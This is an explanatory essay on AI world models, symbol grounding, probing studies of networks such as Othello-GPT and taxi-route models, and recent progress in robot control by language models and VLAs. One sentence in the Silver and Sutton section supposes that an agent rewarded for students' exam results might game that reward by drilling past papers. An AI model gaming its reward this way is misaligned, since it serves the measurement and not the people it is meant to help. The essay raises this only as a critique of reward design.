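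Poor learning from experience is another possible explanation. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and the results suggested that they struggle to improve with practice. Mantell and Stewart report that by October the best models were winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that the best models of six months earlier had struggled with. Better play by a new model shows that its developers' methods have improved, whereas the board-game test measures whether a single model can improve through its own attempts, which is closer to what a new employee does.

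### Experience without a body

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued that AI has learned a great deal by imitating people but needs to learn from experience to get far beyond human knowledge. In their example, an AI that had learned to reason by copying people 300 years ago might have explained the world with Newtonian mechanics. People went beyond Newton by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results, and an AI would have to do the same.

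Silver and Sutton therefore agree with Brooks that an intelligent system has to learn from the effects of its own actions, but unlike him, they don't require the actions to be physical. Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program for proving theorems. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, which served as its environment. An agent's environment could equally be a computer's operating system or laboratory equipment that it operates remotely.

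They proposed four changes to how AI systems learn:

- An agent should learn over months or years instead of treating each conversation as a fresh start.
- It should act and observe through the same digital tools that people use, and through physical instruments where those help.
- Its rewards should come from measured effects, such as a patient's sleep or a student's exam results, and not from a person's opinion of whether an action looks promising.
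- It should develop its own ways of reasoning, possibly with a world model that predicts the consequences of its actions.

The last proposal is close to LeCun's view, but he would use reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted result, while they regard it as the main source of new knowledge. Sutskever's 2023 argument conflicts more directly with theirs, because he thought predicting human text well might be enough to exceed human ability.

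The mathematical results support Silver and Sutton's position fairly well. Models improved most where they could make many attempts and get reliable feedback on each. The Epoch tasks lack such feedback, since no instrument can measure whether a research article has identified the right finding. But Narayanan's emphasis on quick and accurate checking would lead us to expect the same results, so these cases don't show that experience matters beyond the feedback it provides.

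A weakness of Silver and Sutton's rewards is that an agent rewarded for exam results may learn to drill students on past papers. They suggest letting users' feedback change which measurements count, so that a person who feels worse can correct an agent that only tracks their heart rate. This is sensible, but it brings human opinion back into the reward and works best when harm shows up quickly.

In their view, whether an agent needs a body depends on what it is learning. It can get all the programming experience it needs from a computer. To learn which new material makes a better battery, it needs a way to mix chemicals and test the results, but an automated laboratory or human technicians following its instructions could do that. It would learn about clearing tables much more slowly through technicians, because the skill lies in the movements, and a technician can't easily report how hard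 they gripped each plate.

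## Whether models trained on text represent the world

Sutskever argued that a network can predict text well only by learning about the world that produced it. According to an older philosophical argument, however, words connected only to other words never come to refer to anything, no matter how many a machine reads. Researchers can now look for a model of the world inside trained networks, and what they find depends heavily on the training data.

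### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. A person who already speaks another language might manage this, with difficulty. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient languages in roughly this way, relying on their own language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition would lead to more unknown symbols and nothing would show what any of them stood for.

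The conclusion follows if the learner starts with no grounded words and receives only definitions, but it leaves open how many words need grounding. Harnad proposed that the senses ground a basic vocabulary and that other words can be learned from descriptions. Someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a striped horse". He later co-wrote *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which looks for a minimal set of words from which all the others can be learned through definitions. Suppose a dictionary defines "large" as "not small", "small" as "not large" and "giant" as "a large person". The definitions of "large" and "small" are circular, but a reader who already knows "not", "person" and "small" can work out "large" and then "giant".

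Harnad was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, such as STRIPS. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and suggested using them to link names to what the senses detect. LLMs fit neither category well, because they are neural networks but originally received only text.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies, though it has never seen the islands. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, and when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" without being found out. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out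 of some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

Bender and Koller defined meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate by it. They argued that a system that receives only the expressions cannot learn the pairs, however much text it is given. This is nearly true by definition. They also predicted that such a system would eventually reveal its lack of understanding when a question depended on the real world. When they gave the bear question to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction now looks wrong, because current LLMs answer such questions sensibly, and even Brooks has admitted that they became proficient without experience of the world.

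Bender and Koller applied the argument about pairs only to systems trained purely to predict strings. They accepted that a model trained only on Java programs might learn something about what the programs do if the text includes tests that list inputs and expected outputs. The leading LLMs of 2026 also learn from images and from feedback on their answers, so the octopus thought experiment doesn't show that they can't learn meaning, even if it holds for models trained on text alone.

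### Reference at second hand

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argued that even a model trained on text can refer to things in the world. They distinguished reference from other things called grounding. Linking the word "football" to a stored image of a ball, for example, connects two representations inside the same system, but it doesn't explain what makes the image an image of a ball.

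They illustrated this by imagining implants that record everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do. A network that learned to predict the recordings would have much richer data than an LLM, but it would still process only records of other people's contact with the world. By this reasoning, the video that LeCun recommends gives a model more information than text does, but not a fundamentally different kind of contact with the world.

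According to the theories of representation that Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training has preserved it for that reason. Smoke carries information about fire, but that isn't its function, so it can't misrepresent fire. A neuron that evolution has kept because it detects edges misrepresents what is there when it fires at a blank wall.

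LLMs can meet the information condition through the people whose writing they are trained on. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, yet people can talk about it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to the material. An LLM trained on their writing extends that chain. Training for truthful answers can meet the other condition, because it preserves internal states that help the model describe the world correctly.

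The weak point is that human raters often decide which answers are truthful. If they share a false belief, training will reward the model for repeating it, and its internal states may track what raters believe instead of the facts. Program tests and proof checkers avoid this problem, but they cover only part of what people talk about.

Relations between words may also mirror relations between things. The word "red" is used more like "orange" than like "green", and the colour red is also closer to orange than to green. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments by Patel and Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few examples of colour names with their numerical codes, or of directions in a small grid made of text characters. The model could then handle colours that were not in the examples, and even rotated grids. Other researchers found that simple mappings could translate between the representations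 of 12 language models and those of 14 networks trained only on images.

Matching the relations between things isn't enough to refer to them, though. If a network arranged the names of American cities in the same pattern as the cities, the arrangement would also match a mirror image of the country, because every distance would be the same. Something else has to determine that one point stands for Boston and another for Seattle. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the chain of speakers and the history of training do this.

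Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a robot system called SayCan, an LLM broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for other software to carry out. The LLM was never trained on whether the robot succeeded, so attaching it to a body did not change what its words were about. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they added that recent vision-language-action models are different, because their training connects what the robot senses and does with whether it succeeds.

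Their critics object to different steps. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees that reference is the right notion but argues that the problem remains unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. A reader of the blog post compared LLMs to a thermometer, whose reading follows the temperature although it understands nothing. The comparison shows how little follows from reference. Even if a robot's word "coffee" refers to coffee, the robot may not be able to predict a spill. This doesn't refute the theory, since reference doesn't amount to understanding under the theory either.

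### Finding a board in a list of moves

Experiments on small networks address that practical question more directly. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The network received only lists of moves, such as "F4", from 20 million randomly generated games, without the rules or a picture of the board.

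After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorized games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. The error rate on test games was still 0.02%.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate model that learns to read a chosen fact from a network's internal numbers, without changing the network. Othello-GPT produces 512 such numbers at each layer after every move. For each of the 64 squares, a probe learned to tell from these numbers whether the square was black, white or empty. On new games, the probes got 1.7% of squares wrong, or roughly one per board. Even an untrained network preserves some information about its input, but probes on one got 26.2% of squares wrong, or nearly 17 per board.

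A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information it detects. A powerful probe might also compute the board itself from traces of the moves. Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the information than the probe's success alone.

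Simple probes, which only multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, failed in this study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the researchers had been looking for "black" and "white" discs, while the network represented them as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With the new labels, simple probes had error rates below 10%, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). A probe's failure to find a world model therefore does not show that the network lacks one.

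### Places and dates in Llama

Othello-GPT is a tiny network in an artificial world. Gurnee and Tegmark applied probes to real language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave Llama 2 models the names of places and recorded the internal numbers at the end of each name. A probe then estimated the latitude as a weighted sum of those numbers,

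latitude = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

and did the same for longitude. Other probes estimated dates. The fitting procedure penalized large weights to discourage the probe from memorizing its examples.

The models did contain location and date information in this simple form. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused the same data, with 17,381 places in the mainland United States and the release dates of 29,503 songs, books and films. It fitted its probes on half of the examples and tested them on the rest. The models learned rough geography from text, which isn't surprising given how much text mentions which towns are near each other.

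These results show world models only in the loose sense common in interpretability research. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes this sense from that of a model that predicts what an action would do. A network could represent where Boston is without being able to predict where a driver heading west from there will end up.

### Lost in Manhattan

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested navigation in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks then had to produce a valid route to a given destination. In the detour test, the researchers sometimes replaced a turn with a random legal one, and the network had to reach the destination from its new position.

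| Training rides | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, 72% of 32-turn rides have none. If rides were about that long, the fall from 99% to 69% means that a single detour usually made the network trained on shortest paths fail. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the maps implied by the networks' routes. Even the random-walk network's map contained many streets that don't exist, and the team concluded that this network was very far from recovering the true map.

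Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of that network and found a good map. They could identify the taxi's position from the network's internal numbers with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. To test whether the network used this information, they placed the taxi one move from its destination, then edited the numbers to match a different intersection that was also one move away. In 93% of 200 trials, the network chose the turn that would have been correct from the new position. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead.

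They also tested whether the network could predict the result of a move. After they inserted an intersection and supplied a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection grew more than any other for 76.6% of streets. This is close to the function *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*) in the coffee example. LeCun's definition excludes generative models, but this generative model had learned to do much of what the definition requires.

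The network made errors mainly because it lost track of which intersection it had reached. It represents 4,516 intersections in a small part of its 1,600 internal dimensions, so their representations overlap. The direction for each intersection is, on average, 48.1 degrees from the most similar one. When the correct intersection registers with a strength of 1, the most similar one therefore registers at about 0.67, the cosine of that angle, and a moderate disturbance can make the wrong one register more strongly. Many of these errors are harmless because intersections with similar representations tend to allow the same turns. The errors became more serious on long rides far from the destination, which the training data almost never included.

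Beckmann and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by continually reinforcing the correct position. The share of ordinary test rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harsher test, which forced the turn the network assigned the lowest probability three-quarters of the time, success rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of position therefore explains most of the network's illegal turns on ordinary rides, but a much smaller share of its failures on detours.

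The networks trained on efficient routes still do poorly in their analysis. In a network of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths, they could reliably identify only 17.1% of intersections, and the network completed 0.2% of the rides with the harsher detours. It had learned the general direction of the destination but only fragments of a map. Efficient routes don't include examples of what happens after a wrong turn.

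Othello-GPT showed a similar difference. A version trained on championship games made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a version trained on random games, although the championship version also had far fewer games to learn from. Ordinary text is probably between these two kinds of training data. Much of it describes people doing things competently, but it also includes accident reports and questions from people whose repairs went wrong. Reinforcement learning lets the model learn from its own mistakes as well, which may be one reason it has helped so much in mathematics and programming.

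### Kepler without Newton

A network can also predict a world well without finding the simplest law behind it. Johannes Kepler found that *T*² = *a*³, where *T* is the length of a planet's year in Earth years and *a* is its average distance from the Sun as a multiple of Earth's. For Mars, *a* is 1.52 and *T* is 1.88. The formula works for all the planets but doesn't show what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Isaac Newton's theory of gravity gives *T*² = *a*³/*M*, where *M* is the star's mass as a multiple of the Sun's. If the Sun were four times as heavy and Mars stayed at the same distance, its year would be half as long.

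In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits. To find out what it had learned, they gave it a small amount of data on a related task and observed how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have quickly learned to predict the forces on planets. It predicted orbits very accurately, but the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the failure persists in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

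Kepler also predicted orbits without knowing about gravity, so the result mostly shows that a learner can predict accurately without finding the deeper explanation. This undermines the strongest reading of Sutskever's argument. The result is weaker evidence about what LLMs know of physics, because their training text includes Newton's laws and many worked examples. An LLM doesn't have to rediscover those laws from a list of positions, though it may still fail to apply a law it can state.

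### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth show how much language can teach about a sense the learner lacks. Blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of visual words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Blind people's brains also respond differently to "rainbow" than to an abstract word such as "freedom", so they don't seem to treat visual words as purely abstract. But their responses to "rainbow" differ from those to "rain", which they can feel and hear.

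Blind people's knowledge of what things look like has specific gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, by Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use colour to sort them into groups. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of objects whose colour serves no purpose.

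Language seems to best convey facts that people mention often or that follow from an object's purpose. Few people have reason to write that a bear is larger than a cow. The participants could also report the colours but did not rely on them when sorting, much as a probe can find information in a network that the network does not use.

This evidence counts against the idea that a learner must experience something to have a concept of it. It doesn't show that a learner could do without senses altogether, because blind people can touch, hear and move, and use that experience to interpret what others tell them. Harnad's theory would predict both their success and their gaps, since it requires only a basic vocabulary to be grounded. The evidence is therefore more damaging to LeCun's emphasis on visual data than to Harnad's theory.

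### Which version of the claim survives

Some models trained on sequences of symbols have world models, at least of small, rule-governed worlds. Othello-GPT and the random-walk taxi network had internal states that tracked the situation and guided their predictions. Outsiders can't run the same tests on the leading LLMs, because developers keep their parameters private. But GPT-6 Astra's notes in ARC-AGI-3 show that it can at least build a world model in writing.

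The claim that models lack causal contact with the world is more accurate for models trained only on text, although the uranium example shows that indirect contact can be enough for reference. It is no longer accurate for models that act on computers and receive the results, except that these models still can't feel physical forces.

The best-supported claim is that text-trained models have a patchy world model, which is reliable in familiar situations but may fail in unfamiliar ones. Models can also fail to use what they represent. Beckmann and colleagues cite 2026 work by Lepori and others, which found this failure with representations that language models form from the text they are given. An LLM might therefore correctly describe how coffee behaves in a tilted cup but fail to account for this when planning a robot's route to the sink.

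Video generators have also failed tests of basic physics, so patchy world models are not limited to systems trained on language. The taxi networks were all trained on the same kind of symbols, but those trained only on efficient routes learned the worst maps. When building a world model, having data that show what happens after a mistake may matter as much as the choice between words and video.

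## Whether robots yield to the methods that worked for language

A language model that can describe how coffee behaves in a tilted cup may still fail to use that knowledge when it controls a robot arm. For several years roboticists have tried to connect knowledge to control by copying how language models are trained. They pretrain a large network, show it many examples, then let it practise. Progress sped up sharply in the autumn of 2026, and much of it came from general-purpose language models rather than models built for robots.

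### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

Engineers usually build a VLA in five steps:

1. They start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from a great deal of text and many images and can answer questions about a photograph.
2. They collect demonstrations. A person operates the robot remotely, often by moving a second copy of its arms, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the commands.
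3. They attach an output head, a smaller network that turns the large network's internal numbers into a short sequence of movements called an action chunk.
4. They train the system to produce the same chunk as the person did in the same situation.
5. They let the robot practise and train it further by reinforcement learning.

Robots need chunks because a large network is too slow to run before every tiny movement. Suppose a robot has two arms with seven motors each, and each motor needs 50 commands a second. A one-second chunk then contains 14 × 50 = 700 numbers, which the network produces in a single run.

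The output head also faces the problem of multiple possible outcomes that LeCun raised about video. If half the demonstrators carry the cup round the left of a plate and half round the right, a head trained to minimize squared error will output the average path and hit the plate. Many VLAs therefore start each chunk of actions from random noise and refine it in several steps, as diffusion models do with video, so that the arm goes clearly to one side.

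Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague at Robust.AI, describing the demonstrations. People typically record an activity that lasts 10 to 30 seconds and repeat it hundreds of times. Holson credits this method with advances on tasks that engineers could not program by hand. A towel, for example, can bunch up in countless ways, whereas a wooden block can rest on only six sides. A network can learn from examples to pull at a corner of the towel and check whether it lies flat.

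Practice is important because skilled demonstrators rarely drop anything, so their recordings seldom show how to recover. Efficient taxi routes were similarly limited, which is why random walks produced a better map of Manhattan. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a remedy for its model π*₀.₆. People corrected the robot while it practised, and a second network learned to estimate how well each attempt was going. The company then trained the policy with every action labelled as better or worse than expected, and always included the "better" label in the policy's input when the robot was working. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate.

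### What robots borrow from language models

The first step gives the robot knowledge that no demonstrator provided. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that when an early robotics version of its Gemini model was shown a coffee mug, it could choose a two-finger grip on the handle and a safe path towards it. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a system that relies even more on such knowledge. One model observes the room, works out the steps of a task, and checks whether each has succeeded, while a VLA carries out the movements. Together they can handle tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

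Progress in language seems relevant to physical skill. A robot that has learned what a mug is for, mostly from text and pictures, needs fewer demonstrations with mugs. Brooks expected the reverse, with reasoning built on skill at sensing and moving.

Robots don't always use this borrowed knowledge when they act, though. In October, four general-purpose models used the same control software in a simulated test called RoboColiseum. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, one model correctly recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When the instructions told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. The model almost certainly already had the information that pots have handles for lifting, but it didn't use it until the instructions mentioned them.

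### Language models at the controls

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with demonstrations of three-dimensional modelling, including a model of a car's transmission. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and asked for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. In *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) called the results after five attempts "astonishingly good".

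A language model used this way works more like a programmer than like a VLA. It receives a camera image, writes code that moves the arm, runs the code, and examines the next image. It can reason at length before each movement, which helps with slow tasks such as painting but not with tasks that require a quick reaction, such as catching a falling glass.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a larger test, in which language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Sol,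 in 41.

Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without disturbing the packages around it. But in 90 attempts to load a dish into a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

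This pattern fits Moravec's paradox. With the piano and the abacus, the robot has to work out an answer and then press or slide something in a known position. A dish can slip or catch on the rack, and a shirt changes shape whenever the hand touches it. Walking is the exception, because every model managed it even though it evolved long before music or arithmetic.

Trials on physical robots support the same conclusion. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, 30 times each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of trials, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2%, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). With 480 trials, chance alone would typically move such a score by only about two percentage points, too little to explain the improvement. The newer model was also the first to tie a knot in a rope and to spread out a T-shirt. Other models had failed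 the T-shirt task in all 143 valid attempts.

The same model improved at tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl. LeCun argues that language models can search only where words capture the consequences of an action, which suggests they should handle a rolling ball badly. The result doesn't refute him, because a robot that can look again after each small tilt needs less foresight. But it does show that we can't use his argument to predict which physical tasks a language model will fail at.

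Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many tests of this kind. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, so it has an interest in the field's growth. On the five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year and then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every model designed for robots. On tasks that require precision, the best system's odds of success rose 21-fold in those three months, after a year with no measurable progress.

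An increase in the odds of success sounds larger than the resulting change in the success rate, which depends on the starting point. A 21-fold increase in the odds would take a robot from a 2% success rate to 30%, or from 10% to 70%. Playground also found that most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved, that robots are still slow, and that the most intelligent systems cost the most to run.

In one set of RoboColiseum trials, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 32.5 minutes to follow an instruction. When the researchers stopped telling the model how far each movement had missed its target, the time rose to 58 minutes and the success rate fell from 90% to 80%. When they removed the record of earlier steps, the model could pick up a block but, in two of four layouts, repeated the same failed attempt to fit it into a box. Both results suggest that these models get much of their ability from correcting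 mistakes, as coding agents do.

新智元 also reports that all four language models did worse than a dedicated robot policy at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves, but were far better at following instructions and understanding space. For now, it may therefore work best to have a language model decide what to do and a faster network move the hand.

### On the production line

Google DeepMind uses that combination. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's most capable VLA on November 10. Google DeepMind tested the model with the car maker Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on production lines in Hungary and Germany. An Apollo 2 humanoid picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in containers in the order the line required. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96%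 Success Rate* (2026).

凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. The number of trials matters a lot, because if the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could easily be as low as 80%, whereas if it succeeded 960 times out of 1,000, the rate is almost certainly above 94%. Even at 96%, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets in a shift would fail 40 times, and someone would have to deal with each failure.

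Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that a few weeks of further training had improved the model considerably and that its performance fell only slightly when it moved from the laboratory to a real factory line, according to 科创板日报's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026). This is encouraging because robots have often failed at that step, but the claim comes from a company that sells the robot.

Google DeepMind also tested the model in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box and serving food with tongs. Success rates rose by 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20% to 30% faster. The resulting success rates depend on the starting rates. *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, from humanoid.guide, gives the July model with a five-fingered hand success rates of 40% for a ziplock bag, 44% for tying a rubbish bag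 and 32% for using a dustpan. If the ziplock bag task improved by the same proportions, its success rate would now be between 52% and 80%.

Four kinds of evidence are easy to confuse:

| Evidence | Example | Result | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Language models controlling a Unitree G1 | 61 of 100 episodes for the best model | Whether it would work with real friction, slippage and wear |
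| Laboratory trials | XDOF's two-armed robots | 41.2% of trials | Whether it would work in a stranger's home |
| Proof of concept | Apollo 2 at Mercedes-Benz | 96% success | Number of trials, speed, hours without help |
| Sustained deployment | Waymo's driverless taxis | A paid service in several cities | How much human help it needs |

No general-purpose robot with hands has published results of the fourth kind comparable to Waymo's. Figure reported a 56% completion rate for chores in homes. These were still trials, although they come closer to daily life than laboratory tests do.

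### The argument from touch

Brooks argued in September 2025 that training on ever more video would not give robots skilful hands. Many engineers had concluded from the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models that a large network with enough data can learn almost anything. Brooks thought they had overlooked how much each success depended on the form in which the data reached the network.

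For speech, telephone companies had spent decades compressing calls, so engineers already knew which parts of a sound people need to understand it. Programs cut the signal into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands before the network learned anything. For images, cameras preserved the layout of a scene, and convolutional networks copied a structure that biologists had found in the brains of cats and monkeys. For language, writing had already broken speech into reusable pieces, and a tokenizer divided the text into units that suited the network.

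People have never developed a similar way to record touch, store it, send it elsewhere and play it back to another person. Brooks therefore thinks companies that train humanoids on video are collecting the wrong data. He names Figure, which planned to train on first-person video of people at home, and Tesla, whose workers wore five cameras on helmets and backpacks while folding shirts.

The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the vibrations of an object that is starting to slip, and others detect gentle pressure or the stretching of the skin. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match lying on the table, and takes four times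 as long.

The demonstration shows how much touch helps, but the woman did light the match. She could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, which a robot with a camera and bare metal fingers cannot do. So the demonstration doesn't show how well anyone could manage with vision alone.

Surgery provides better evidence on that question. For about two decades, surgeons stitched tissue with da Vinci robots that gave them almost no sense of force, and they learned to judge tension by watching the thread and the tissue. If a person can do a task through a robot without feeling anything, the camera images contain enough information to do it, and a network could in principle learn it from recordings. Holson describes the corresponding limit, which is that a robot trained on demonstrations can't do better than the person operating it.

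The history Brooks cites also doesn't fully support his argument. Networks have since learned to recognize speech from raw sound waves, and many vision systems have replaced convolutions with a more general design. In both cases, engineers needed less built-in structure as data and computing power grew. But his simpler point that a network can't learn from a signal nobody has recorded still holds, since these networks relied on microphones and cameras.

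The results since then are mixed. A language model has now tied knots and spread out T-shirts, the kind of work Brooks had in mind. But Holson had explained in advance why cloth might be easy. Folding a towel takes little force, a simple pinch holds it, the camera shows whether the grip is good, and an error of a centimetre or more does no harm.

The July version of Gemini Robotics unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in, with the same hand, in only 36%. To screw a bulb in, the hand has to find the start of a thread that the camera cannot see, which people do by feel. Unscrewing it requires no such search. Two tasks aren't enough to prove that touch makes the difference, since screwing a bulb in also requires more precise alignment. But Brooks's theory predicts this gap, whereas a general lack of training data gives no reason to expect it.

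Adding a sense of force helps. In *ForceVLA*, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave a VLA readings from a force sensor at the robot's wrist and tested it on tasks with a lot of contact, such as inserting a plug. Average success rose by 23% over versions of Physical Intelligence's π₀ model. About two weeks after Brooks criticized Figure, the company introduced a humanoid with fingertip sensors that can detect a weight of three grams, so it was apparently already working on touch.

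Recording touch during demonstrations is harder than building sensors. Brooks describes one attempt by Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand mounted parallel to their own, about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the person's finger movements and records what it touches, while the person feels the forces on its joints. This links a skilled person's movements with the touch data a robot would receive, but someone has to wear the device for every hour of data.

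Brooks's second objection is that robots learn a policy, whereas he suspects that people often follow a plan, such as finding the match, turning it round and striking it, and use touch to adjust each step. If so, a robot would have to learn both the steps and the adjustments. This view brings him closer to LeCun than he was in 1990. Google DeepMind already has part of this structure in its pairing of a planning model with a VLA.

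### Holson's household events

Holson proposed Olympic events for humanoids, with fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old could do. In one, the robot has to hang up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button. In another, it has to clean peanut butter off its own hand. These tasks are a fair test even if a different machine would do them better, because companies sell humanoids on the promise that they can do whatever people do with their hands.

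Physical Intelligence took up the challenge and reported in December 2025 that versions of its π₀.₆ model, trained further on each task, had completed the hardest task in three of the five events. A robot got through a self-closing door with a lever handle, used a key, and washed a greasy frying pan. Overall, the robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. They could not do the dress shirt because the gripper was too wide to fit in the sleeve.

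Physical Intelligence's robots did this three months after Brooks had cited the events as evidence of how far robots had to go. Washing a greasy pan and turning a key both involve forces that a camera can't detect directly, and the robots had simple grippers with nothing like human skin. These feats are consistent with Brooks's argument, because he accepts that a robot hand can learn a particular task but denies that the skill will carry over to others. Physical Intelligence trained on the same tasks it attempted, so its results don't test that claim.

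A better version of the test would use tasks the company had never seen. Brooks writes that anyone can easily think of another fifteen or thirty tasks that have little in common with Holson's. If a single model could do most of the tasks on a secret list after a few minutes of practice in an unfamiliar house, it would come close to meeting both LeCun's criterion of fast learning and Brooks's criterion of general dexterity.

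### The shortage of robot data

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Science Robotics* in 2025 of a "100,000-year data gap", the time a person would need to read the text used to train a language model. LeCun gives a figure of 400,000 years in his slides, at nine hours a day, or about 1.3 billion hours. One of the largest publicly described collections of robot data, from the company Generalist, held 270,000 hours in November 2025. By LeCun's figure, language models had nearly 5,000 times as many hours of data.

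The ratio is only a rough guide, because an hour of reading and an hour of washing up don't contain the same amount of useful information. Robot data also varies less than its quantity suggests. A network learns less from a thousand recordings of one towel on one table than from a thousand recordings of different towels in different homes.

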